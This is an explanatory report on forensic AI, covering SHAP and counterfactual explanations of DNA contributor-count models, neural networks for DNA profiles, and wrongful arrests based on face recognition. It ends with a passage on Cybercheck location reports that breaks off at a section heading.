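An analyst has to estimate the number of contributors to enter into a program such as STRmix, since nobody knows the true number in a real case. Taylor and Humphries (2024), in *deepNoC*, note that if the number is too high, people who left no DNA tend to get likelihood ratios that mildly favour their having contributed. An overestimate can therefore count against an innocent suspect.

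At the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), the Dutch government's forensic laboratory, DNA experts use a machine learning model to help them estimate how many people contributed to a DNA profile. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in forensics*, Veldhuis, Ariëns and colleagues (2022) slightly modified a model the institute had developed earlier, built a display that explains each prediction, and showed it to the institute's experts.

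### Nineteen numbers for each sample

The simplest way to estimate the number of contributors is to find the locus with the most alleles, halve that count and round up. Six alleles at one locus must come from at least three people. The method undercounts contributors in mixtures of many people, in which alleles overlap or drop out. In test results that Taylor and Humphries reproduce, it gave the right answer for only 9% of five-person mixtures.

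The NFI model uses 19 numbers, called features, to summarise a DNA profile. They include the maximum allele count (the count at the locus with the most alleles), the total allele count across the profile, the number of loci with five or six alleles, and the number of peaks below 800 rfu. Many low peaks suggest that other alleles have dropped out and that more people contributed than the visible alleles indicate. The remaining features describe allele counts, peak heights and how common the alleles are in the population.

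To train the model, Veldhuis and colleagues started with 590 profiles that the institute had made from the DNA of 1,174 donors, with one to five people in each sample, so the laboratory knew the right answers. They added 5,000 simulated profiles to fill the gaps between the real ones. About half of the features were distributed differently in the simulated profiles than in the real ones, but the model still performed better after training on both sets, even when tested only on real profiles.

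The model is a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. A person could follow any single tree, but not all of them together. The institute's earlier version sorted each profile into one of five categories and was right 83% of the time, according to Taylor and Humphries. Veldhuis and colleagues changed it to predict a number with decimals. A prediction of 3.1 suggests more certainty than one of 3.4, which is close to rounding up to four. They found that this version could be more accurate, so the 83% is only a rough guide to the accuracy of the tool they explained.

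At 83% accuracy, about one prediction in six is wrong. An analyst interpreting a single profile needs a way to tell whether the prediction for that profile is likely to be wrong.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is a post-hoc method that gives each feature a share of the credit for a prediction. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the underlying calculation in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a game among players who had contributed unequally. In SHAP, the features are the players, and the proceeds are the difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction, which is about 3 for the NFI model.

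The formula, which *Verified SHAP* (2026) gives in slightly different notation, is:

φ(i) = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φ(i) is the SHAP value of feature i, n is the number of features, S is any group of features that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of features in S. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 6. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction when only the features in S are known, so the last bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i joins the group. The fraction in front gives equal weight to every order in which the features could become known.

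Suppose a model uses three features, and for one profile its average predictions are as follows (the figures are invented).

| Known features | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| Maximum allele count | 3.5 |
| Total allele count | 2.6 |
| Low peaks | 3.3 |
| Maximum and total | 3.1 |
| Maximum and low peaks | 3.6 |
| Total and low peaks | 2.9 |
| All three | 3.2 |

Three features can become known in six different orders. The maximum allele count comes first in two of them, and each time it raises the prediction from 3.0 to 3.5, a change of 0.5. In one order it comes just after the total and raises the prediction from 2.6 to 3.1, again by 0.5. In another it follows the low peaks and raises it from 3.3 to 3.6, by 0.3. In the last two orders it comes at the end, raising the prediction from 2.9 to 3.2, also by 0.3. The average over the six orders is:

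(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 6 = 0.4

The maximum adds less once the low peaks are known because the two features partly repeat the same information. The same calculation gives −0.4 for the total allele count and +0.2 for the low peaks. Adding all three to the average prediction gives back the model's answer:

3.0 + 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 3.2

An analyst can now see that two features raised the prediction and one lowered it before the model rounded the result to three. With 19 features, there are more than half a million possible groups of features, so programs use shortcuts instead of evaluating every group.

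### Counterfactual examples

SHAP values show why the model predicted three contributors. An analyst hesitating between two and three may also want to know what would have made it predict two. A counterfactual explanation provides a profile similar to the one in the case, but with some features changed so that the model predicts two.

A useful counterfactual changes few features and changes them by small amounts. Veldhuis and colleagues measured the distance between two profiles like this:

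distance = (1/19) × sum of (difference in each feature / range of that feature)

Dividing by the range stops features with large values, such as the total allele count, from swamping the rest.

Making the example realistic is much harder. The features depend on one another, so changing them at random will produce combinations that no DNA sample could yield, and an analyst would learn nothing from them. Veldhuis and colleagues give the case of a total allele count of 150 with a maximum of 2 at any locus. Their model uses 23 loci, so the total could be no more than 46.

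Their method, Realistic Counterfactuals (ReCo), avoids most of these combinations by starting from profiles in the training data:

1. The analyst chooses the other answer, for instance two contributors.
2. ReCo collects every training profile for which the model predicts two.
3. It compares each of them with the case profile, looking at the distance and at how many features differ. It drops any profile that another one beats, and takes the middle one of those left.
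4. It changes features back to their values in the case profile, one at a time, for as long as the model still predicts two.

ReCo uses SHAP to decide which feature changes to try undoing. In the paper's illustration, the prediction drops from four contributors to three. One feature's SHAP value falls from 0.300 to 0, which helps explain the drop, so ReCo keeps the change to that feature. Another feature's SHAP value rises from −0.200 to −0.150, which works against the drop, and a third feature's value hardly moves, so ReCo tries to undo the changes to both features.

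Veldhuis and colleagues compared ReCo with three other methods. One returned the closest training profile, which was always realistic but differed from the case profile in many features. Another altered features at random, which required the fewest changes but scored badly on realism. ReCo did fairly well on both realism and number of changes. Their realism score is crude, however, because it counts only exact matches to pairs of values in the training data. The later *CountARFactuals* (2024) uses a generative model made of random forests both to produce counterfactuals and to measure how plausible they are.

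The analyst knows that the model gives the other answer for a ReCo counterfactual, because the program has run the model on the altered profile. But some of the remaining changes may not be necessary. ReCo only tries to undo changes that seem irrelevant according to SHAP, and it stops the first time that undoing one would alter the answer.

### The picture and the analysts

Veldhuis and colleagues combine the SHAP values and the counterfactual in one picture. A line of text at the top gives the prediction, with decimals and rounded. The 19 features and their values are listed below it. Blue bars mark the features that pushed the prediction up, and red bars mark those that pushed it down. On the right, grey bars show how large each value is compared with its usual range. Arrows show how far each value would have to change for the model to predict the number the analyst has chosen.

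In one example, the model correctly predicted 3.22 for a three-person mixture. The maximum allele count, the number of loci with five or six alleles, and the number of low peaks all pushed the prediction up. For the model to predict two people instead, six features would have to fall, some by a lot. In another example, the model wrongly predicted four contributors for a three-person mixture. The picture showed that lowering the total allele count from 98 to 96 would have changed the answer to three.

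Eight NFI experts who worked with a model of this kind in casework took part in the evaluation, which used these two profiles. Veldhuis and colleagues discarded the answers of one expert who failed a qualification test. The experts said which numbers of contributors they were considering and whether they thought the prediction was correct after seeing only the prediction, after seeing a standard explanation, and after seeing the new picture. The standard explanation was a SHAP chart for the profile the model got right and a table of counterfactual changes for the one it got wrong.

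Either explanation made three of the seven experts more confident in the correct prediction. Four noted how much would have to change before the model predicted two, and ruled that number out. The SHAP chart confused two experts, and one trusted the prediction less after seeing it. For the wrong prediction, the table didn't change anyone's trust in the model's answer, while the chart made two experts trust it less. Five wrote that they had begun to doubt the prediction, but not all of them changed their answers. One pointed out that with a total of 98 alleles, two of the peaks could be artefacts.

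The experts also chose their favourite explanation.

| Explanation | Easiest to use | Most appealing | Most complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Counterfactual table | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Combined picture | 5 | 5 | 5 |

These results are encouraging, but the study was very small. Veldhuis and colleagues did not measure whether the experts became better at estimating the number of contributors, because the experts were new to explanations of this kind and did not fully understand many of the features. The experts also saw the feature values for the first time along with the explanations, and two said that these values, rather than the SHAP chart, had made them more certain. A plain list of the 19 values might have had some of the same effect.

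Two profiles cannot show how often a wrong prediction comes with a small change that would alert the analyst to the error. To find out whether the picture helps analysts catch errors, researchers would have to give them many profiles of known origin, including many that the model gets wrong, and compare their final answers with and without it. The model could also be wrong about a profile that is far from any boundary, and the picture would then make the wrong prediction look reliable. Veldhuis and colleagues warn that the explanation describes the model, not the underlying data.

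Even so, someone in a criminal case could act on a reason like the example of 98 and 96. The analyst could look again at the faintest peaks, or run the DNA software with three contributors as well as four. A defence expert could ask for the same rerun and compare the likelihood ratios, but only if the laboratory had kept the picture and handed it over. The Netherlands Forensic Institute says its DNA software, DNAxs, already has an audit trail, which would be a natural place to store the picture.

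### A tree that anyone can follow

A laboratory can avoid post-hoc explanations by using a simpler model. *Estimating the number of contributors to a DNA profile using decision trees* (Kruijver, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) proposed a single tree for this task. A decision tree is a series of questions, each of which leads to another question or to an answer. In a made-up example, the first question is whether any locus has more than four alleles and, if so, the next is whether the whole profile has more than 90. An analyst can write down the route through the tree, and a defence expert can check it by hand.

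The tree was right for 77% of 466 test profiles. Its designers also tried a random forest, and Veldhuis and colleagues report that the simple tree was more than 10% less accurate than the forest. The tree also depends heavily on software that filters out stutter and other false peaks before anyone counts alleles. Kruijver and colleagues found that the performance of these filters was crucial. If a filter lets through a false peak, the tree will give a clear explanation of a wrong count.

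### Networks that read the signal

Taylor and Humphries built a deep neural network, deepNoC, that uses far more of the data. Instead of 19 summary features, it takes up to 50 peaks at each of 24 loci, with 89 pieces of information about each peak. It has no height threshold and removes a peak only if another network calculates a probability above 97% that the peak is false. A network of this size needs more examples than a laboratory can make, so they trained it on 90,000 simulated profiles and then adjusted it with 371 real ones from a public archive.

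Kruijver and colleagues used profiles from the same archive, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows how often each method was right, including the simple method of halving the highest allele count.

| True number of people | Allele counting | Decision tree | deepNoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 91% | 100% |
| 2 | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| 3 | 84% | 82% | 87% |
| 4 | 58% | 60% | 88% |
| 5 | 9% | 66% | 78% |

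The last column comes from Taylor and Humphries's tally of right and wrong predictions, with 334 correct out of 372, or 90%. In their own comparison, they give deepNoC a higher score of 93% for five-person mixtures. That score also counts smaller mixtures as successes if the network did not mistake them for five-person ones, so it isn't comparable with the tree's 66%.

The test profiles were not identical, and the NFI's 83% comes from different profiles made with a different DNA kit. Valtl, Monich and colleagues (2021), in *A series of developmental validation tests for Number of Contributors platforms*, noted that there was no standard way to validate such systems. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* points out that even the true number of contributors can be debatable, because a donor may have left too little DNA to detect. On simulated profiles with up to ten people, deepNoC's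 accuracy was only about 72%.

deepNoC explains its predictions without SHAP. Besides the number of contributors, the network estimates how much of each peak is real allele, how many alleles there are at each locus, and how much DNA each person left. A program draws these estimates over the profile, so an analyst who disagrees with the result can look for the peak where the disagreement starts. The NFI picture doesn't allow this, because an analyst can't tell from a high maximum allele count which peak at the locus might be false.

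Taylor and Humphries also tried a version without the extra estimates and saw no noticeable difference in accuracy, so building in some explanation does not seem to have made the network less accurate on this task. However, the extra estimates show only part of the calculation, because the network feeds them into its later layers along with a great deal of other information that the analyst never sees. One of the estimates, how much of a peak is allele, is also weakly supported. Nobody can know the exact amount for a real peak, so when the researchers adjusted the network on real profiles, they used its own earlier estimates as the right answers.

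A simpler safeguard may help as much as the explanations. The network gives a probability for each possible number, and when it is wrong, it tends to spread the probability over several numbers. If a laboratory rejected any prediction with a probability below about 95%, it would leave roughly one profile in ten to its analysts, and the network would be correct on about 95% of the rest.

Taylor and Humphries suggest adding Shapley values later to show which loci mattered most. Researchers have already computed these values for a different network. Forensic Science SA, the state laboratory in South Australia, used to have two people independently read every DNA profile and mark which peaks were real. In 2021 it replaced one of the two readers with a neural network. *Validation of a neural network approach for STR typing* (Volgin, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) had reported 99.7% accuracy in detecting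 alleles in reference profiles, which come from known people and are much easier to read than crime samples.

In *A novel application of Shapley values for large multidimensional time-series data*, Elborough, Taylor and Humphries (2024) set out to explain that network's decisions. A profile contains 31,200 measurements, far too many to try in every combination. They took the signal around one peak, in all six dye colours the instrument records, and replaced whole colours with zeros to see how the network's answer changed. They kept the two colours that mattered most, divided each into three parts and repeated the process, then did so once more. The whole procedure took about a second.

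In one case, the network classified a small peak as pull-up, a false peak that appears when a strong signal in one colour leaks into another. The method gave a Shapley value of 0.94 to a section at the same position in a different colour, and −0.03 to the small peak itself. A person reading the profile would also explain the small peak as leakage from a bigger one.

More recent work has mostly aimed at accuracy. *Peaks on Trial* (Büthker, 2026), a master's thesis written with the NFI, describes a network that reads peaks slightly better than DNANet, an existing network for the same job, scoring 0.934 against 0.923 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Small peaks remained the hardest to classify, and they often determine whether an extra person who contributed little DNA can be detected. *Intelligent deconvolution algorithm for mixed STR profiles* reports that a network for separating mixtures did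 well on data from the sequencing machine it was trained on but much worse on data from other machines.

### Whether the explanation matches the model

A faithful explanation correctly describes what the model did. SHAP values always add up to the prediction, but many other sets of numbers would too, so that alone doesn't make them faithful. The values depend on how the program fills in the features it treats as unknown.

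Suppose a model uses only the maximum allele count, and in the training data the total allele count always rises and falls with it. For one profile, the maximum moves the prediction from 3.0 to 3.4. One version of SHAP fills in an unknown feature with values drawn at random from other profiles. Knowing only the total then leaves the average prediction at 3.0, so SHAP credits the full 0.4 to the maximum. Another version fills in only values that fit what is already known. Since the total determines the maximum, knowing either one moves the average prediction to 3.4, and each feature gets 0.2. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the model had used the total.

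The random version gets the right answer here, but it has to run the model on impossible profiles like those ReCo was designed to avoid. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes both versions and notes that they have different mathematical properties. *Verified SHAP* calls the choice between such definitions a central question. It offers a way to calculate guaranteed limits on a neural network's exact Shapley values. That would rule out errors from computational shortcuts, but an analyst would still have to decide which definition to use.

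The South Australian method has a similar difficulty. Elborough and colleagues replaced parts of the signal with zeros, although a real instrument always records some background noise and the network had never processed a blank stretch. They saw no significant effect, but suggest using noise instead in future. They also report that the explanations agreed with those of human experts. This agreement is reassuring about the network if the explanations are faithful, but it doesn't show that they are faithful, because an inaccurate method that tended to highlight large nearby peaks would often agree with the experts too.

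Different methods can also give different reasons for the same prediction. In the NFI's correct example, three of the six arrows pointed to features that SHAP had identified as main reasons, and three pointed to other features. Neither method was necessarily wrong, because they are designed to answer different questions. But a lawyer who asked an analyst for "the reason" could get two different lists of features. People can also deliberately build explanations that hide what a model uses, so a court should be wary of an explanation that only the vendor has checked.

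### Heat maps for forensic images

Photographs and scans don't come with a list of 19 named features, so researchers usually explain image models with heat maps. One way to make a heat map is to cover a small patch of the image with black or grey, run the model again and record how much its output changes. The program repeats this across the whole image and colours the patches that changed the output most. Elborough and colleagues did something similar with DNA signals. The image method has the same weakness as theirs, because the covered images may be unlike any in the training data.

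Many forensic models could use such maps. Lefèvre and Tournois (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Diagnostics in Medicine and Forensic Science*, describe neural networks that look for signs of fatal hypothermia in scans of bodies, and others that find diatoms, microscopic algae that can help show that a person drowned. Most of this work was still research, and forensic pathologists did not seem to be using AI in practice at the time.

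In one experiment, a network distinguished cut marks on bone from marks left by trampling with 91% accuracy on 20 samples, while experts averaged 63%. Experts who misclassify more than a third of the marks would struggle to judge whether a heat map had highlighted the right part of a mark. Taylor and Humphries foresee the same problem with deepNoC, which may detect a contributor that analysts cannot see. They say using it would take a leap of faith, and that this faith may be difficult to convey to a court.

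## The "93 percent match" and other arrests based on face recognition

The DNA analysts in the Netherlands could see why a model had predicted four contributors. A police officer who asks for a face search usually gets much less information, often just a name, a photograph and a number. In December 2023 an officer in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, received the number 93 and the name of Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away. Eight months later Dillon was in jail, accused of trying to lure a child out of a restaurant. Prosecutors dropped the charge, and he is now suing the police.

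### From a photograph to a ranked list

A face search starts with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person, often from a security camera. Dillon's lawyers describe the steps in ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). The program finds the face in the image, sometimes resizes or enhances it, and turns it into a list of numbers called a template. It compares this template with the template of every photograph in a database and gives each photograph a similarity score. It returns the photographs with the highest scores as a list of candidates, which can include dozens or hundreds of faces.

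Each template in this invented example has only three numbers, though real templates are longer. The score is 100 minus the average difference from the probe.

| Photograph | Template | Average difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe image | 52, 31, 78 | | |
| Person A | 50, 40, 68 | 7 | 93 |
| Person B | 60, 25, 65 | 9 | 91 |
| Person C | 20, 70, 41 | 36 | 64 |

Person A comes first with a score of 93, but the calculation doesn't measure the probability that A is the person in the probe image. If the vendor had chosen to subtract twice the difference, A would score 86 for the same two photographs. Some real systems use a scale from 0 to 1,000. The numbers in a real template don't stand for anything as simple as the width of a nose, because a neural network learns them from training pictures. The program is therefore a black box even to its operator.

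### How many strangers score 93

To use a score as evidence, an officer needs to know how often strangers score that high. Suppose tests show that one stranger in a million scores 93 or more against a probe image, and that the person in the image always does. The likelihood ratio for such a score is a million. But a search of a large database compares the probe with millions of strangers. The next table assumes that the database holds one photograph of each person and that the culprit is among them.

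| People in the database | Expected strangers scoring 93 or more | Chance that a person with such a score is the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 1 | 50% |
| 20 million | 20 | 5% |

In the bottom row, the likelihood ratio turns odds of 1 to 20 million into odds of 1 to 20. If the culprit isn't in the database, the search will still return about 20 innocent people with scores of 93 or more. Florida's main police system, the Face Analysis Comparison and Examination System (FACES), held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including mugshots and driver's licence photographs.

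A poor probe image makes this problem worse because it contains less of the detail that distinguishes faces. If blurring meant that one stranger in 100,000 scored 93 or higher, the largest database would produce about 200 lookalikes. Yu and Wessler, who work on surveillance at the ACLU, cite studies that found more false matches for women, people of colour, the young and the old. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the top-ranked algorithms show very small differences between groups in the latest US government tests.

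Police often follow a face search with a photo lineup, in which a witness looks at pictures of the suspect and several "fillers", people known to be innocent. Dillon's lawyers argue that a lineup can't independently confirm the search result. The program picks a suspect who resembles the culprit, and police then choose fillers who resemble the suspect. Even an innocent suspect will therefore probably look more like the culprit than the fillers do. The ACLU (2024) made a similar argument in the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested when she was eight months pregnant.

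Suppose, for illustration, that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time. An identification then has a likelihood ratio of 6, which would raise the 5% in the table to about 23%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses pick 50% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the probability rises only to about 6%, though the witness may be just as confident.

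### The case against Robert Dillon

Most of the public detail about Dillon's case comes from his lawyers, and no court has tested their account. Shortly before midnight on November 2, 2023, police responded to a report that a man in a McDonald's had repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The next day an officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the security footage. Dillon's lawyers believe the face search used these photographs rather than frames exported from the video. They describe the man's face as shadowed and turned away from the camera.

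US forensic guidance cited in the complaint recommends 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes, with the lower figure suitable only in ideal conditions. The lawyers believe the image fell short of accepted standards, but they give no measurement.

The investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, sent the pictures to nearby agencies. James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, replied on December 15. According to O'Connell's notes, Walters told him a face recognition program had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. Dillon's lawyers allege that Walters did not mention how many candidates the search had returned, what the others had scored or how poor the image was, and they found no sign that O'Connell asked.

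Even the program's identity is unclear. In June 2026, ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) attributed the result to the Pinellas County sheriff's system, which is FACES. The amended complaint, filed five weeks later, does not name the program that Walters used and no longer lists the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant.

O'Connell phoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon recalls saying that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. He says O'Connell replied, "I'm convinced it's you."

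On January 10 another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who chose Dillon's and wrote that she was 100% sure. She had described the man as a regular customer. That should have raised doubts about Dillon, who lived five hours' drive away, even though it might also make her choice seem more reliable than that of a witness who had seen a stranger once. Two days later, an analyst found that licence plate cameras in the county had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles around the time of the incident. That alone proves little, since he could have come another way or the cameras could have missed him.

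The file has no entries between January 19 and July 31, when O'Connell asked for a warrant. The table compares what he knew by then with what he put in the application, according to the lawsuit.

| What O'Connell knew | What the application included |
|---|---|
| The manager called the man a regular customer, and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away | Neither fact |
| Plate cameras had not recorded Dillon's vehicles | Nothing about the search |
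| Dillon had denied being there and described his scar | Nothing about the call |
| The manager had been busy and had not followed the encounter | A statement that her description of the man was similar to the girl's |
| She saw the six photographs one at a time and then all together | A description of the lineup as "sequential" |
| Department policy treated face search results as leads only | The "93% match", with no such warning |

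A judge signed the warrant the next day, and a deputy arrested Dillon at home on August 26, 2024. He spent a night in jail and put up the title to his truck to post bond. Prosecutors dropped the case on October 24. Biometric Update, citing a local news report, attributes this to text messages Dillon gave them, which indicated that he had spent the day of the incident at work as usual and which an investigator could have requested ten months earlier.

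Each agency has placed the responsibility elsewhere. Jacksonville Beach police responded that only prosecutors decide whether to go ahead with a warrant. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably kick anyone out of his office who offered a face recognition hit as probable cause, the reasonable grounds that US law requires for an arrest. The Pinellas office said that results "are never 'matches'" and that O'Connell was wrong to find probable cause from one alone. He also had the manager's identification, but according to the lawsuit, that merely repeated the program's mistake. Waters's office declined to comment on the lawsuit while it is pending, according to Common Dreams.

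Dillon is asking for damages and for new police policies. No ruling on his claims had become public by early December 2026.

### Lipps, Williams and Killinger

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent almost six months in jail over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, where a woman had used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars. According to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*, a detective compared the suspect with Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures and concluded that they were the same person. Nobody from the police department contacted her before US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025. Her bank records later showed that she had been buying cigarettes and depositing cheques in Tennessee when the police believed she was in Fargo.

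Accounts differ on which image the police used for the search. Tom's Hardware reports that they used surveillance footage. According to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), Lipps's lawsuit alleges that an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo used the photograph on the fake card, and that Lipps did not look like the woman in the footage. If so, the program could have matched the photograph on the card very well and still led police to the wrong person, because a forger can use anyone's photograph.

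Tennessee first held her while it dealt with alleged probation violations, which accounts for part of her detention. Fargo's former police chief has conceded that there were "investigative errors" and that officers should not have used the tool. But the city denies her claims and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the $10 million suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

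Most of the police involved in Kimberlee Williams's case were not told that her name came from a face search. After someone impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties, a bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to an email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. Yu and Wessler write that the bank investigator told police in one county that face recognition had been used, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her.

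Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. The detectives compared the photographs themselves, thought she looked like the suspect and did not check where she had been. They also failed to investigate a name on a fraudulent cheque. Guards at a military base in Oklahoma found the warrants in June 2021 during a routine identity check. Williams spent six months in jails in two states, and the last charges ended that December, according to the ACLU of Maryland.

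Jason Killinger's arrest in Reno, Nevada, in September 2023 began with a casino's face recognition system, which matched him with a man the casino had banned. Killinger had documents that could have settled whether he was that man, including a valid driving licence, a pay stub and his vehicle registration, according to Intelligibberish's *168 Days in Jail Because an Algorithm Said So* (2026). The website also reports that the officer admitted under oath that the arrest "never should have happened", and that Killinger accuses him of falsely reporting the documents as fraudulent. In *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, Burt (2026) points to officers' training and their reliance on private security systems as issues in a Reno lawsuit.

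The ACLU counted 15 known wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States as of June 10, 2026. The most recent addition was Jalil Richardson, whom the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had arrested over a car theft. Dillon's lawyers write that the office described the search result as an "85% match" and then relied on a lineup, although Richardson had been at work 400 miles away. They say he spent nearly three months in jail, while *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (Action News Jax, 2026) reports more than 50 days. In more than half of the 15 cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup.

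The true number is almost certainly higher. The list does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024, and people can only report a mistaken face search if they learn that one took place. The count also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches led police to the right person.

### What the defence may learn about a search

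Willie Lynch learned very little about the face recognition search that led to his 2015 arrest in Jacksonville over a $50 crack cocaine deal. An analyst at the sheriff's office had sent officers his photograph and criminal history, although the program had given the match a low score. She testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked. Neither the detectives nor Lynch received the photographs of the other possible matches. A Florida appeals court upheld his conviction in 2018 because he had not shown that those photographs would have helped him, which would have been hard to do without seeing them.

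A New Jersey court took the opposite view in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023). After a robbery at a shop in West New York, New Jersey, a state intelligence centre searched for the robber's face and found no match. Detectives then sent the footage to the New York City police, who took a different still from it and returned Arteaga as a "possible match". Two witnesses picked him from photo lineups.

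Arteaga's lawyers asked for the program's name, version, code and error rates, the original and edited pictures, the full list of candidates with their scores, and the analyst's qualifications. Prosecutors argued that the search had only been an investigative tool and that their case would rest on the witnesses. The trial judge refused the request, but the Appellate Division reversed, drawing on its earlier ruling about TrueAllele's source code in the Pickett case. It reasoned that the defence could use the information to challenge the witnesses' identifications and the police investigation, or to point to another suspect.

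The court recognised that a lead can affect the rest of a case even if the jury never hears about it. The candidate list could be particularly useful to the defence. If the person ranked second lived a street away from the shop, for example, his name would help Arteaga more than the software's source code would.

Later disputes have focused on what police tell the judge who issues a warrant. In Cleveland, police did not mention the face recognition search when they applied for a warrant to search the home of a murder suspect named Tolbert. The trial judge excluded the evidence they found there, and prosecutors appealed, according to the ACLU of Ohio.

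On November 6, 2026, a federal judge allowed Osorio's lawsuit to continue. Judge Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. He saw good reason to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he had identified Osorio. The ruling doesn't decide the lawsuit, and the detective denies wrongdoing.

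### The police view that a match is only a lead

Police agencies and vendors generally agree that a search result is not proof. Under a Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet policy, a result is an investigative lead and does not establish probable cause. Jacksonville Beach has a similar rule, and the vendor Clearview AI requires police to acknowledge that its results are "indicative and not definitive". On this view, officers caused the wrongful arrests by breaking the rules, and the technology is still useful.

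The invented figures above support much of this argument. A search that narrows 20 million people to about 20 could save a lot of work if someone then checks where those people were. Police could reasonably phone someone who has a 5% chance of being guilty, but that chance is far too low to justify an arrest.

However, the lead-only rule has not reliably prevented wrongful arrests. According to a 2024 ACLU submission cited by Tom's Hardware, police made the arrests despite explicit warnings in at least five of seven wrongful arrest cases. Jacksonville Beach's order requires officers to make their own "identity determination" but does not explain what that involves. Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could reasonably think a photo lineup was enough.

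### Whether an explanation would have prevented the arrests

An explanation of how the program scored Dillon's photograph would probably not have prevented his arrest, because the serious mistake was to treat a resemblance as an identification. The program was meant to find similar faces, and Dillon may well have looked like the man in the restaurant. A faithful heat map might have highlighted the eyes and jaw, which could have made O'Connell even more convinced.

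A one-page report on the search would have been more useful. It could have listed the size of the database, the number of candidates, their scores and the quality of the probe image. If the next five candidates had all scored 92, a score of 93 would clearly not have singled out Dillon. The report should also have stated how often photos of two different people score at least 93 when the probe image is that poor, which can only be learned through validation. None of this requires an interpretable model or access to source code.

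The search report could have helped O'Connell, but the judge may have needed it more. O'Connell already had several reasons to doubt the match, while the judge, on Dillon's account, had only the score, the lineup and a misleading description of the witness. But the judge would have depended on O'Connell to pass the report on, and an officer who leaves a plate search out of an application can also leave out a list of candidates. Requiring the report to be sent directly to the prosecutor and the judge would help, though it would not require disclosure of the plate search or the phone call.

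The other arrests also involved failures that a better explanation of the score could not have fixed. If Lipps's account is correct, the detective might have been more careful had he known that the search used a picture from a forged card, but he still needed to ask where she had been. In Williams's case, two of the three police forces did not know about a face search, so they had no reason to ask for an explanation of one. Killinger could offer the officer proof of his identity on the spot. Police also cannot rely on a second look at the photographs, since experiments show that people often make mistakes when they check algorithmic face matches by eye.

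Some places have responded by restricting what police can do with a match, regardless of how well they understand it. Detroit no longer lets officers seek an arrest warrant based only on a face search and a photo lineup. It agreed to this in a settlement with Robert Williams, another man its police had wrongly arrested. Indiana law has a similar restriction. Such a rule would have blocked the warrant for Dillon as O'Connell wrote it. But a rule that covered only lineups would not have protected Lipps or Kimberlee Williams, because the detectives in their cases compared the photographs themselves.

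## Cybercheck: location reports that could not be retraced

Cybercheck, a program made by the Canadian company Global Intelligence, produced reports that placed suspects near crime scenes and gave a percentage for the accuracy of each result. The company sold these reports to American police departments but did not keep the data behind them. So people accused based on the reports had much less to examine than Robert Dillon, whose lawyers could at least compare his photograph with the security footage.

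### What Cybercheck was supposed to do

Adam Mosher, the company's founder, described the method as a prosecution witness in an Ohio murder trial. The Ohio Court of Appeals, in *State v. Black* (2024), summarised his account, and Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) adds details from his other testimony. Together they give these steps:

1. An investigator enters basic details of the case in an online portal.
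2. The software searches the internet for a person's email addresses, social media accounts, phone numbers and other identifiers, and combines them into a "cyber profile".
3. It looks for wireless devices that the person's phone has tried to connect to. Phone apps constantly search for open connections, Mosher said.
4. Since those wireless devices have physical locations, it infers where the person was.
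5. It writes a report with an accuracy figure.

Mosher testified that no human was involved after the first step, and that the system used more than 700 algorithms and a million lines of code. Police needed no warrant because the program supposedly drew only on open source data, meaning publicly available information. It could allegedly locate someone years after the event, for as little as $309 a case.

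Mosher said in November 2022 that 345 agencies had run about 24,000 Cybercheck searches since 2017. An NBC News article archived by the AI Incident Database gives a later count, which a court took from New York prosecutors, of nearly 8,000 cases and nearly 300 agencies in 40 states. A case may involve several searches, but that wouldn't explain why the later count has fewer agencies. Wired found 13 cases in which prosecutors planned to use the reports at trial.

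### The wrong date in Akron

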